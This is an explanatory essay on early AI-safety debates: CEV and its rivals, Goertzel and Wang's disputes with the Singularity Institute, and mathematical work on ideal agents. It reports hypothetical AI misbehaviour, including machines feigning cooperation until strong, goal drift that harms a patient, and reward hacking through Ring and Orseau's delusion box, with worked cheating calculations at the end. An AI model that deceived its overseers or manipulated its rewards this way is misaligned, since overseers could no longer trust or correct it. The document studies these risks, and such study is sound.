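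### Goertzel's alternatives

Goertzel (2010), in *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, was wary of any being that would overrule people in the name of what they really want. He rewrote the story of Fred and Steve to be about marriage. Fred wants to marry Susie because he is unconsciously attracted by her resemblance to his mother. A more self-aware Fred might be disgusted by this, but most people would not want a machine to decide that he doesn't really want to marry her. Goertzel thought that outgrowing one's own illusions is part of being human, and that a machine that skips to the end of the process takes something away.

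Yudkowsky had partly anticipated this. He hoped CEV would set a few background rules for the world and leave the details of individual lives alone, so Fred could probably marry whoever he liked. As an example of an existing background rule, he gave the fact that people grow old, weaken and die.

Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition (CAV) starts from the goals people have now. It treats goals and beliefs together, because what a goal means often depends on a belief. The machine searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on four criteria:

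1. It is logically consistent.
2. It is compact.
3. It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
4. Evidence supports its beliefs.

Fred's wish to kill Steve goes into the calculation like any other. It would probably be excluded from the result because few people share it, regardless of what a better version of Fred would think.

The result depends on how the designers define "average". If they measure similarity in the town by the ordinary average distance between the machine's fine and the fine each person wants, the best fine is $1,000. Sixty people want that fine and 40 want none, so the average distance is $400, compared with $600 for no fine. If they average the squares of the distances instead, the best fine is $600. As the power increases, the best fine approaches $500. The evidence criterion favours no fine, because 35 of the supporters rely on a false belief,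 but the designers also choose how much weight to give evidence.

Goertzel listed several such choices and regarded them as an advantage, because different groups could use the method and argue about the settings. He suspected that CEV would need just as many if anyone wrote it down as precisely. He was probably right, since someone has to decide, for example, how much less a wish should count if it is hard to understand. But whoever makes these choices can determine the result, as the person who chooses the average in the town example determines the fine.

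Readers took CAV to mean averaging people's opinions, which Goertzel had not intended. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, renamed the idea coherent blended volition (CBV) and gave most of the work to people. They modeled it on a method that had helped South Africans end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents explore possible futures together in great detail. Participants come to understand one another and may find options none would have thought of alone. The result must preserve enough of the essence of each person's view for that person to accept it. Internet tools would extend the process to all of humanity, perhaps with an AGI as moderator, and the outcome would guide the AGI's goals.

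The townspeople might agree on free treatment and no fine if everyone attends one appointment where a doctor explains the cure. Audrey Tang, later Taiwan's digital minister, used the term "coherent blended volition" for the outcome of an online public consultation that vTaiwan held about the ride-hailing company Uber. Her article is listed as further reading in GreaterWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*. A consultation about ride-hailing is far easier than one about the goals of a superintelligence, but nobody has tried even a consultation of that kind with CEV.

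### Waser's principle of cooperation

Waser proposed giving the AGI a moral principle instead of having it first collect people's wishes. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, his "Rational Universal Benevolence", presented at AGI-11, holds that the moral course is to cooperate while letting everyone freely pursue their own goals. The AGI may form its own goals, but it must not force others into a life they would disagree with. In the town, it would refuse to impose the fine however many people voted for it.

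The proposals differ even more if 99 people want the fine and only one objects:

| Proposal | 60 for the fine, 40 against | 99 for, 1 against |
|---|---|---|
| CEV | No fine, given the false beliefs described above | A fine, if the 99 would still strongly want it after extrapolation |
| CAV, judged on similarity alone | $1,000, $600 or about $500, depending on the average | $1,000, $990 or about $500 |
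| CBV | Whatever all 100 can accept | Whatever all 100 can accept, so one person can block the fine |
| Rational Universal Benevolence | No fine | No fine |

Waser offered a different formulation in *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, a post on LessWrong. He proposed that an agent should not be selfish, should not be short-sighted or "over-optimize", and should advance all consciously willed goals, counting both their number and their diversity. He argued that CEV would converge on cooperation, because people depend on one another and it is rational to behave ethically to get help. One reader replied that the post was much too confused to program an AI with. The third goal also brings back the problem of conflicting wishes. Making one's neighbours take the cure is a willed goal too, and the formula includes no rule for weighing it against their goal of refusing.

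Like Fox and Shulman, Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that cooperation would benefit a machine much stronger than people. They thought such a machine might do better by appearing cooperative and cheating when it could get away with it. They cited psychological studies in which people who feel powerful care less about others' suffering, though these studies are weak evidence about machines.

The objection works against the prediction that an intelligent machine will choose to cooperate, but designers could build the principle into the machine. Waser's *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* later considered giving machines moral emotions that they could not alter, just as people cannot alter theirs. The designers would still have to define "force" for a machine that takes instructions literally, which is as hard as defining "harm". They would have to decide, for example, whether raising the insurance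 premiums of people who refuse the cure counts as force.

### Could anyone carry out CEV?

Goertzel doubted that CEV could realistically be implemented in the foreseeable future. He thought CAV might become realistic within a few decades, once scanners could read the brain from outside. Programmers could immediately test a simple version on software agents with explicitly stated goals. Tim Tyler, a commenter on his post, asked what would happen if intelligent machines arrived long before such scanners.

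Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that CEV might require the machine to model everyone on Earth and how their values would change as they grew wiser and influenced one another. The machine would have to behave safely before it had enough computing power to finish. Hibbard had already complained in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that Yudkowsky did not explain which values would motivate the machine while it was still developing.

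Yudkowsky agreed that writing CEV as an ordinary program would be hopeless. He expected programmers to teach it to a machine that was already generally intelligent, and he thought approximate predictions might be enough. For example, the machine might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support some proposal, without knowing what any particular person would decide. Pollsters make similar predictions about elections, but they can check their methods against real results. CEV's predictions couldn't be checked this way, because they concern what people would want if they knew more and had grown up further together.

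Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He recognized that even a good future might shock the judge, just as much about the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans of 1800.

### Would people's wishes converge?

Hibbard found it hard to imagine that people's values would converge. Goertzel and Pitt saw no strong reason to expect it either, since equally intelligent people form different values from different experiences. Yudkowsky answered that many disagreements depend on factual mistakes, which more knowledge would correct. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out, because two hostile peoples each want the other to lose, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, add up.

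This is plausible for the town, where knowledge removed 45 people from the dispute. But knowledge can also create disputes. Everyone in a valley may support a dam until the engineers publish a map of the villages it will flood. Goertzel added some evidence from his own software for reasoning with probabilities. When it repaired an inconsistent set of beliefs one belief at a time, it sometimes finished very far from where it had started, even though a consistent set was close to the original. He acknowledged that CEV was not exactly the same kind of process.

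Yudkowsky would let the programmers try a few different definitions of what humanity wants. If none worked, he wanted the project to fail visibly and safely. Hibbard objected that a safe failure would not stop anyone else from building a superintelligence by another method. By the Singularity Institute's argument, another team would then probably build an unsafe one, so the failure would do little more than delay that outcome.

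Hibbard was less fair when he accused Yudkowsky of planning a "final" state for humanity, because Yudkowsky expected people to replace CEV. At the time, Hibbard wanted the machine to keep learning from people and to combine their happiness into a single value. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he later retracted this proposal because such a machine could maximise its reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will.

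### Who decides whose wishes count?

The programmers of a general AI decide whose values it follows, at least at first. Yudkowsky thought that they deserved no more say than anyone else, and he defended this with a thought experiment. Suppose al-Qaeda's programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. An outsider would not advise them to trust their present beliefs, and they would not advise an atheist American to trust his. Both sides could accept an AI that followed what everyone would want if they knew more, because each would expect the other to end up agreeing with it. This is a good argument for developers who fear that they may be wrong, but it gives developers without that fear no reason to share control.

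"Everyone" also needs a definition. Yudkowsky started with the humans alive today and would include chimpanzees only if those humans' extrapolated wishes favored it. He rejected extrapolating each person's wishes separately and granting them individually. He argued that a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals, but separate individuals could never revise the rules between them. Extrapolating each mind separately might also treat infants as finished minds and never let them grow into ordinary adults.

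A collective procedure can endanger minorities. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80% of humanity remained selfish after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He still refused to write a bill of rights into the first program, because he expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow the programmers to switch the machine off before it took irrevocable effect, but not to steer it.

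Hibbard thought that governments would not leave the choice to programmers. He recalled that the US government had suppressed the work of George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied to patent an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard expected the government to take over any small group that came close to building an AGI. If so, officials with no commitment to any of these procedures would choose whose wishes counted.

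### What Yudkowsky and MIRI said later

In his 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky called the essay itself obsolete because he had confused a starting point for the machine with a pleasant world to live in. He moved his rules about agreement and influence to the pleasant world and kept the basic proposal, though he added that he might scrap it in 2005. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* slightly overstates this when it says that he considered CEV obsolete almost as soon as he had published it.

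He did not, and Goertzel and Pitt still listed CEV among the institute's recent research subjects in 2012. Two years later Sotala, then at MIRI, and Yampolskiy counted it among the approaches in which a machine learns people's values. They thought these were the only top-down proposals that properly accounted for the complexity of human values, and among the most important to work on. But they warned that there may be several valid ways to extrapolate values and no objective grounds for choosing between them. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought CEV was far out of reach for a first attempt at AGI, because what the machine would have to learn was too complicated.

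## Why did leading AGI researchers reject the Singularity Institute's view?

Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang were both trying to build an AGI, so the Singularity Institute's argument was about what would happen if their own projects succeeded. Both agreed that AGI could be dangerous and that its safety was important. But they rejected the claim that nobody should build an AGI without first having a theory, or even a proof, that it would be safe. Goertzel gave his reasons in a blog post in October 2010, and in the first half of 2012 both men debated the issue in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director.

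### The Scary Idea

In the autumn of 2010 Goertzel described his current AGI project on his blog, and followers of the institute posted many objections in the comments. Several told him that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness amounted to killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel did not blame the institute's leaders for these comments, but readers kept asking what he thought of its views, so he wrote *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was his name for the claim that pursuing advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to end the human race.

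He conceded that AGI was a potential existential risk and could, in the worst case, wipe out humanity. He thought the same of nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrow AI. What he disputed was "highly likely". He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject without finding a clear argument for it, so he put one together from things he had heard and read. It had four premises:

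1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. Goertzel found this plausible but was not convinced, because great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly turn into something with no respect for them. He disagreed. Human values already take many forms and have changed throughout history, so he thought them fairly robust.
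3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level, and people could do little to stop it. He thought a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously matched a highly intelligent human. He expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual.
4. A hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect people's right to exist. He had no strong sense of this probability. He thought it depended on features of the AGI that researchers would discover by experimenting with early systems.

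His answer to the second premise is the least satisfactory. Human values have changed a great deal, but always in people with human brains, who still feel pain and get bored. Yudkowsky worried about a machine that lacks one of these values altogether, and history has no examples of that.

The first premise annoyed Goertzel most, because he kept hearing it. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) discusses a class that he and his father taught at Rutgers University in 2010. Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, gave a guest lecture and told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When Goertzel asked why, she said that a random mind had effectively no chance of being friendly. He answered that nobody wanted to build a random mind, and that he wanted to build one with a roughly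 human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and bring it into society. By his account, she then retreated to saying that the risk was not zero and it was better to be safe than sorry.

Goertzel's answer defeats the argument from random minds, but the institute's case doesn't need that argument. One reader of the dialogue restated the case in four steps: a hard takeoff makes an AI enormously powerful, its goals become fixed, goals that omit anything important to people then lead to horrible results, and an AI will not arrive at human values by itself. This version applies even if designers try hard to get the goals right. Its most important premise is the fragility of value, to which Goertzel gave his weakest answer.

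### Would a powerful machine need people?

Some readers on LessWrong liked Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence might bring empathy. In *Ben Goertzel*, a discussion of his post there, one commenter argued that an intelligent AGI would prefer endless cooperation with humans to a modest short-term gain from destroying them. Another asked how much empathy the commenter had for an *E. coli* bacterium. The first commenter answered none, because people and bacteria cannot cooperate to mutual benefit. Critics replied that a powerful enough AGI would likewise be unable to benefit from cooperating with people.

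Someone then brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain from trade. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because it frees her to spend more time on law. But the lawyer cannot turn her secretary into a second lawyer. If a machine could easily turn people, or the matter they are made of, into something more productive, trading with them would no longer be its best option. This is a good reason not to rely on trade for protection from a machine that has such technology and does not care about people, though it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one.

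Readers also disagreed about how suddenly AGI might arrive. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010), suggested that because AGI researchers saw the difficulties every day, they imagined success as a kind of Manhattan Project, with plenty of money for safety. The commenter thought it might instead resemble the Wright brothers' first flight, with a few people in a basement stumbling on the last missing insight. Others objected that first prototypes usually achieve little and need decades of improvement. So far, Goertzel's expectation of a fairly gradual path has held up better than the commenter's scenario, since large companies developed the general-purpose systems of the 2020s and released them in successive versions.

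### Doubts about proof

Goertzel also doubted that provably safe AGI was possible. He argued that a proof applies to the real world only if its assumptions hold, and physicists sometimes revise even the laws of physics. In an example he admitted was outlandish, no proof could rule out aliens who are waiting for humanity to reach an IQ of 333 before eating everyone. A theorem might guarantee that a system will pursue a given goal, but nobody knew how to define "safety" precisely enough to serve as that goal. He also suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. He thought his own GOLEM design might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

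The objections about aliens and changing laws of physics would apply equally to an engineer's calculation of the load a bridge can carry, which relies on assumptions but is still useful. The difficulty of defining G is a more serious objection, and the institute had raised it too. Muehlhauser told Wang that Friendly AI looked impossible at present, but that researchers should attempt it because it might be the only way to a good future.

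In *Ben Goertzel*, defenders of the institute compared AGI to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts that nobody has tested. In a self-improving AGI, those parts might include whatever stops it from killing everyone. A sceptic replied that programmers should test it. The defenders answered that testing the complete system could itself set off a hard takeoff, so programmers had to check it before running such a test.

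One commenter suggested a compromise in which researchers would build AIs somewhat more intelligent than any human but would not let them modify themselves. The AIs would submit each proposed improvement for people to inspect, and would also work on the proof of Friendliness. The commenter thought this would be safer than building nothing until there was a proof, provided the project could stay a year or so ahead of reckless rivals. The commenter also thought it was more likely to keep that lead than a project that waited for a proof. The concern about rivals is reasonable, because a proof would be of little use if somebody else had already built AGI. But the plan depends on people being able to inspect the work of AIs more intelligent than they are.

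### The missing argument

Three days after Goertzel's post, *What I would like the SIAI to publish* asked the institute to set out its reasoning with probabilities, a comparison with other risks, and an account of what would be lost by slowing AI research. Goertzel commented that a formal argument would probably support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because the premises were so uncertain. A simple calculation illustrates his point. Suppose disaster requires three things to be true, and each has a probability, given the others, of between 10% and 90%. The probability of disaster is then anywhere from 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

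In 2012 Goertzel was still waiting for the institute to defend the Scary Idea. He asked it to repudiate the idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was a shared intuition. Muehlhauser chose the last for the time being. He said that the view was common at the institute but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the argument.

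Goertzel found little to dispute in Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter and thought most people who expected a singularity would accept it. He read it as saying only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but the published chapter called human extinction the default outcome.

### Can a goal be stupid?

Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. By this definition, a machine that turned every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse could be highly intelligent. Goertzel still thought the goal was stupid and somehow "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only when judged by Goertzel's own goals, and that the machine would have no reason to give it up. One reader complained that Goertzel's intuitions were too vague to be right or wrong.

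Goertzel then predicted that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with the Mickey Mouse goal if people let it interact freely with the world and revise its top-level goals in the light of experience. Working out how to pursue explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he expected real minds to do much of their work in other ways and to drift from some goals toward others. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. He added that the institute had none for the opposite view either, although it paid people to think about such things full time.

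*Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012) applied this disagreement to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel accepted that almost any level of intelligence might in principle go with almost any goal, but he wanted to know which combinations were likely. He proposed in his "Interdependency Thesis" that in practice a mind's intelligence strongly affects which goals it will probably have. He thought a superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate pi would soon end up with a less idiotic goal.

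A reader answered that pi was a terrible example, since plenty of clever people happily devote themselves to looking for patterns in its digits, proving theorems about it and building supercomputers to calculate more of it. The reader was right that pi can occupy an intelligent mind, but those people also want other things, such as food and friendship, and neither side had an example of an intelligent mind with only one goal.

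Goertzel also rejected Omohundro's drives, which he thought would appear only if many separate AIs competed for resources. Muehlhauser was right that competition is not necessary. Resources help even a single machine carry out its plans, and Omohundro's chess robot had no rivals. Goertzel had a better objection to Bostrom's version, which said that certain means are useful for a "wide range" of goals. That does not show that they are useful for the particular goals of a machine that people design with care. Goertzel also doubted that "optimising" would describe a superhuman mind very well. He compared this to a dog's view of a human as an "eating and mating power".

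### Raising an AGI and studying it

Goertzel wanted to learn about AGI ethics from experiments. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids, study both how they thought and how they behaved morally, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to build a superhuman AGI, pause, or build an "AI Nanny" to watch over the world. Goertzel worried more about malicious people getting hold of early AGIs than about a hard takeoff.

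At the 2008 AGI conference, Goertzel and Stephan Vladimir Bugaj had already sketched how an AGI's ethics might develop in stages, like a child's. They drew on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought that children first obey to avoid punishment, then follow the rules of their society, and may later reason from principles. They also drew on Carol Gilligan, who emphasised care for others. They thought an AGI would need to combine reasoning under uncertainty with simulations of what other people experience. A robot that has taken a child's toy, for example, would have to know the rule against taking things and also imagine the child's distress.

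Goertzel and Pitt turned the experimental approach into nine recommendations in 2012. They thought nobody could guarantee a Friendly AGI, but that developers could make one much more likely:

- **The design.** Give the AGI the ability to acquire ethical knowledge of different kinds, and a stable hierarchy of goals.
- **Its upbringing.** Teach it ethics through a lot of interaction suited to its stage of development, and keep the first rounds of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.
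- **Its surroundings.** Connect it closely to the "Global Brain", the network of people and computers, help people with opposing views to reach agreement, and create a community of AGIs that support one another.
- **The research.** Develop AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, and build advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

The last recommendation is the opposite of the institute's advice. Goertzel and Pitt feared that once computing infrastructure was good enough, people who cared little about ethics could build an AGI by brute force, so they wanted people who did care to build one first.

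Goertzel and Pitt preferred to develop AGI in the open. They argued that more people could find mistakes in public code, and they distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. Secrecy could also fail if a member defected or outsiders seized the project. They admitted that terrorists might copy an open project. Terrorists had so far made little use of dangerous public knowledge, apparently because few had the engineering skills, but Goertzel and Pitt could not estimate how long this would last.

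The researchers did not expect governments to succeed in banning AGI research. They thought officials could not tell AGI research from useful ordinary software before an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that convinced the public that human-level AGI was near. Even a workshop of a dozen AGI experts had tried to devise tests for progress toward AGI and had not reached definite conclusions. After such an achievement, the technology would be too valuable to give up, and countries could hide their research more easily than a nuclear test.

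The main weakness of the experimental programme is that early systems may reveal little about later ones. Bostrom had warned that a machine may cooperate while it is weak and stop when it is strong. A well-behaved artificial toddler would be encouraging, but researchers could not infer from it how the same design would behave with a thousand times the ability. Goertzel would reply that ability will grow gradually and researchers can keep checking, so his programme depends on his answer to the third premise being right.

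Goertzel's fallback was the AI Nanny, a machine that would watch over everybody, and he thought Muehlhauser and Salamon had dismissed it too quickly. They expected its builders to need a way of keeping its goals stable while it rewrote itself. Goertzel saw no need for it to rewrite itself radically, even if it was much more intelligent than people. Muehlhauser replied that any advanced AI would want to improve itself, as Omohundro had argued. The proposal also had a political problem, because someone would have to build and control the machine, and Goertzel's paper with Pitt had explained why nobody should trust a small group with that power.

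### Pei Wang and the education of machines

Wang disagreed with the institute about what intelligence is. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012) begins with his definition, the ability to adapt to one's environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. For example, a nurse in a crowded emergency ward does not know what is wrong with every patient and has no time to find out, so she acts on what she knows and learns from what happens. AIXI has unlimited computing power, so Wang did not count it as intelligent. He thought most of the institute's conclusions were about machines like AIXI and had little to do with his own system, NARS, or most other AGI projects.

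His definition also led him to expect that an AGI's goals would change. An adaptive system derives new goals from the ones it has and from its beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose a care robot starts with the goal of keeping a patient healthy:

1. It learns that people who walk every day are healthier, so it adopts the goal of getting her to walk.
2. It has no time to work out its reasons afresh each morning, so it pursues the walk as a goal in its own right.
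3. It learns that she walks further when she is worried about her health, so it adopts the goal of keeping her worried.

The third goal works against the first, although each step was reasonable given what the robot knew. After thousands of such steps, the robot's behaviour may depend more on its experience than on the goal its designers gave it. Wang did not think this was always bad, since much of what people value does not follow from their biology either. But it meant designers could not make an AGI safe by choosing its initial goals. Even an AGI with perfect goals could do damage out of ignorance in a new situation.

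Wang therefore thought that AGI safety was mainly a matter of education. He compared researchers to parents, who cannot ensure that a baby will never become a criminal but can bring the child up well. Researchers could likewise control an AGI's experience, especially in its early years. They would learn how to do this mostly by working with "baby AGIs", so they could not solve the safety problem first. He said that most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach but had not bothered to criticise it. This was his impression, but he edited the field's journal and was in a good position to judge.

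Muehlhauser agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals would change with experience, but he expected its final goals to stay the same, for the reasons Omohundro and Bostrom had given. He argued that if a superintelligence's only final goal was to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros.* in half an hour, people could be confident that it would, even if they could not predict its moves. He added that researchers could work on some safety problems before an AGI existed, such as how to extract consistent preferences from people.

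Bostrom showed that a machine has a reason to keep its final goals, but Wang doubted that a machine with limited knowledge and time could do so. People, for example, sometimes break diets they have good reason to keep. Nobody in 2012 could say whether a very capable AGI would keep its goals as reliably as Bostrom's ideal agent. Designers must get stable goals right at the start, but Wang's view is not obviously more reassuring, because an AGI whose goals drift can lose good ones.

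Several readers made a similar objection. One thought there was a good chance that Wang was right, but said that in that case building an AGI sounded "deeply irresponsible". This reader argued that children routinely grow up to be awful people, and that an AGI would lack the drives and physical limits that make people fairly predictable. Wang's argument, the reader said, was a reason not to fund safety research but gave no reason to keep funding AGI. Others replied that most children turn out to be ordinary adults, and that an AGI's teachers, unlike parents, could raise their pupils in a virtual world, monitor their thoughts and copy the most successful pupils. Another reader asked how safe everyone would be if an average person suddenly had superhuman power.

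The advantages could be considerable if the teachers understood the thoughts they were monitoring. But Wang said that education could not guarantee safety, so his argument was much stronger against the institute's remedy than against its fears.

### Facts, definitions and the burden of proof

Part of this dispute was about words. Muehlhauser offered to stop using "intelligence" and to speak only of the ability to achieve goals. That removes the questions of whether AIXI is intelligent and whether the Mickey Mouse goal is stupid. Three disagreements about facts remain, which no experiment of the time could settle: how suddenly AGI would arrive, whether a mind with limited resources keeps its final goals, and whether a human-like design and upbringing would produce human-like values.

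The two sides also disagreed about whether safety concerns justified slowing research. Wang said that only more research on all related topics could make AGI safer. Muehlhauser asked whether he would say the same about research that made bird flu more dangerous to humans. Wang answered that nobody yet had the evidence or arguments to justify asking other researchers to slow down. Goertzel said that in a democracy a rough intuition is often enough to start a project, but anyone who wants to stop other people's work needs an ironclad argument or a lot of hysteria. This fairly describes most research, but governments require evidence of safety in advance for new drugs and nuclear power stations, which can harm people who never agreed to the risk.

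A smaller dispute of the same kind concerned orthogonality. A reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel argued that anyone who thinks intelligence limits a machine's goals should have to show it. Goertzel thought Bostrom had to show that strange goals were likely.

The burden of proof matters less if people put numbers on the risks and benefits. Goertzel had answered the Holocaust comparison by saying that people who avoided building a beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother, since AGI could cure diseases and extend life. A commenter on *What I would like the SIAI to publish* calculated that a 0.1% chance of killing 6.5 billion people is as bad as killing 6.5 million for certain. Another replied that a 0.2% chance of saving everyone would outweigh that risk. A third said that neither figure was decisive if more work could improve the odds.

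About 150,000 people die every day, or 55 million a year. Suppose, very generously to Goertzel, that AGI would prevent every death from the day it was built. Delaying it a year for that extra work would then mean 55 million more deaths, which is about 0.84% of 6.5 billion people. Counting only people already alive, the delay is worth it if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 0.84 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of research would cut the risk from 50% to 45% should therefore favor waiting, while someone who puts the whole risk at 0.5% should not. The arguments about the grandmother and the Holocaust therefore depend on the disputed facts.

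### Goertzel and Wang in 2025 and 2026

Wang's views remain close to what he told Muehlhauser. The February 2026 revision of his online guide still includes his advice to speed up AGI research.

Goertzel has continued to argue with the institute's successors and allies. In May 2024 he answered a paper on guaranteed safe AI with the post "Provably Safe AGI is Potentially a Very Dangerous Concept". On 1 October 2025 he responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, in which he wrote that his conclusion was largely the same as in 2010. He recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company Webmind in 2000 to persuade its staff to stop building AGI, or at least to think hard about safety, and had also shown him Flare, the language Yudkowsky was developing to create an AGI.

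Goertzel still thought Yudkowsky treated intelligence as pure optimisation and ignored the experience and relationships that shape real minds. He now offered evidence that intelligence and values go together. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend compassion further than most other mammals. Developers can also influence the behaviour of large language models through training.

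The comparison with animals is weak because mammals also feed and protect their young, and this, rather than intelligence, could explain their warmth. Evidence from language models supports his view that people can teach values to machines. But if developers can train equally capable models to behave well or badly, that counts against his view that intelligence and values are closely connected. One reader pointed out that Goertzel had misdescribed the book, which warns about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and does not say that a beneficial AGI is impossible.

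He was more worried about the transition to superintelligence. He thought machines could eliminate jobs faster than new ones appeared, and that countries too poor to pay their citizens a basic income could face terrorism and repression. He also feared that alarm about AGI would drive its development underground or leave a small elite in control of it. He wanted many people to develop and govern it together.

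In 2010, Goertzel had declined to estimate the odds of a hard takeoff. By 2026, he and his opponents largely agreed about how fast AGI would advance. In the debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he told Shapira that he expected AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and a massive increase in its abilities within the following six to twelve months, perhaps sooner. He also agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone. When Shapira asked for the probability of doom, he jokingly answered "π percent", because he thought nobody had a rational way to estimate it.

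He called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but his position was more cautious than his attacks on it suggest. He said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would very probably become compassionate even if it started out nasty, and had not quite managed it.

Shapira then asked Goertzel to imagine a dial that could make every AI group in the world reach its breakthroughs twice as fast. Goertzel said he would turn it up, because he expected his own group to reach them first either way. Doubling everyone's speed would also halve the time for studying early AGIs before superhuman ones arrived, and his 2010 plan had depended on that time.

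## What did mathematical work on ideal agents show?

Goertzel, Wang and Muehlhauser argued mainly from intuition and analogy, but at the AGI conferences of 2011 and 2012, a few researchers used mathematics to study some of the same questions. They defined ideal agents precisely enough to work out what each would do. They found that agents designed only to maximize reward could benefit from cheating, as could some agents with other aims. Researchers then proposed designs that avoid particular ways of cheating, but nobody proved that any of these designs was safe overall.

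### The shared framework and AIXI

The papers use a framework that Hutter had developed for AIXI. At each time step, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The record of all actions and observations so far is the history. The agent has a utility function over histories and beliefs about how the environment responds to actions. For each action it could take now, it considers every observation that might follow, assumes it will then act as well as possible, and repeats this for later steps. It then takes the action with the highest total expected utility.

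AIXI is a reinforcement-learning agent. Part of each observation is a reward, a number that the environment sends, and AIXI's utility at each step is simply the latest reward. Its beliefs come from a preference for short explanations. It treats every computer program that would have produced its observations as a possible description of the environment, and it gives a history h the probability

ρ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|)

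where the sum runs over all programs q that fit h, and |q| is the length of q in bits. Suppose AIXI has watched a lamp go on and off six times. If the program for "alternate forever" takes 10 bits and the one for "alternate six times, then stay off" takes 15, the shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. AIXI therefore expects the lamp to keep flashing.

Hutter showed that AIXI maximises expected reward, but no computer can run it, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. A cut-down version learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules. Theorists studied the ideal version because more intelligence would not cure a fault that remains even with unlimited computing power. Wang objected that such agents have little to do with real AGI projects. His objection applies to all of this work, but it is weaker against results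 about cheating, because cheating often takes less computation than doing the task as intended.

### The delusion box

A designer who wants a robot to explore might reward it for moving forward without hitting anything, but the robot will soon learn to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau used this example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, a paper for AGI-11, to introduce a more general shortcut, in which an agent changes what it observes. They imagined a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent's senses. The box at first passes every observation on unchanged, but as part of each action the agent can send it a program, which the box applies to every observation before the agent receives it. A real robot could do the same by holding a photograph of a tidy room in front of its camera.

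Ring and Orseau gave the box to four kinds of agent, which plan in the same way but have different aims:

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in each observation | Sets the reward to 1, the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show it has reached its goal | Produces those observations sooner than real work would |
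| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of the next observation | Produces a sequence it can easily predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many theories of the environment as possible | Avoids constant use, because its own program teaches it nothing about the world |

Suppose honest work earns the reinforcement learner 0.6 a step, while the box can show it 1.0. Over 100 steps it would earn 60 by working and 100 by cheating, so it cheats if it is sure that the box works. If it is unsure, let p be the probability that the box exists. Ring and Orseau compared the worst case for cheating with the best case for honesty:

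- An agent that tries the box earns 1 if the box exists and, at worst, nothing if it does not. It expects at least p.
- An agent that works honestly earns 0.6 if the box exists and, at best, 1 if it does not. It expects at most 0.6p + (1 − p), which is 1 − 0.4p.

Cheating is certain to be better when p is greater than 1 − 0.4p, which happens when p is above about 0.71. An agent that expects 0.6 from honest work in either case would switch to cheating once p passes 0.6.

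The goal-seeking agent may try the box on much weaker evidence that it exists, because the agent's utility halves with every step of delay. If real work would reach the goal in 10 steps and the box could display success in 3, the two routes have utilities of 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻³. The agent therefore tries the box if the chance that it exists is greater than 1 in 128.

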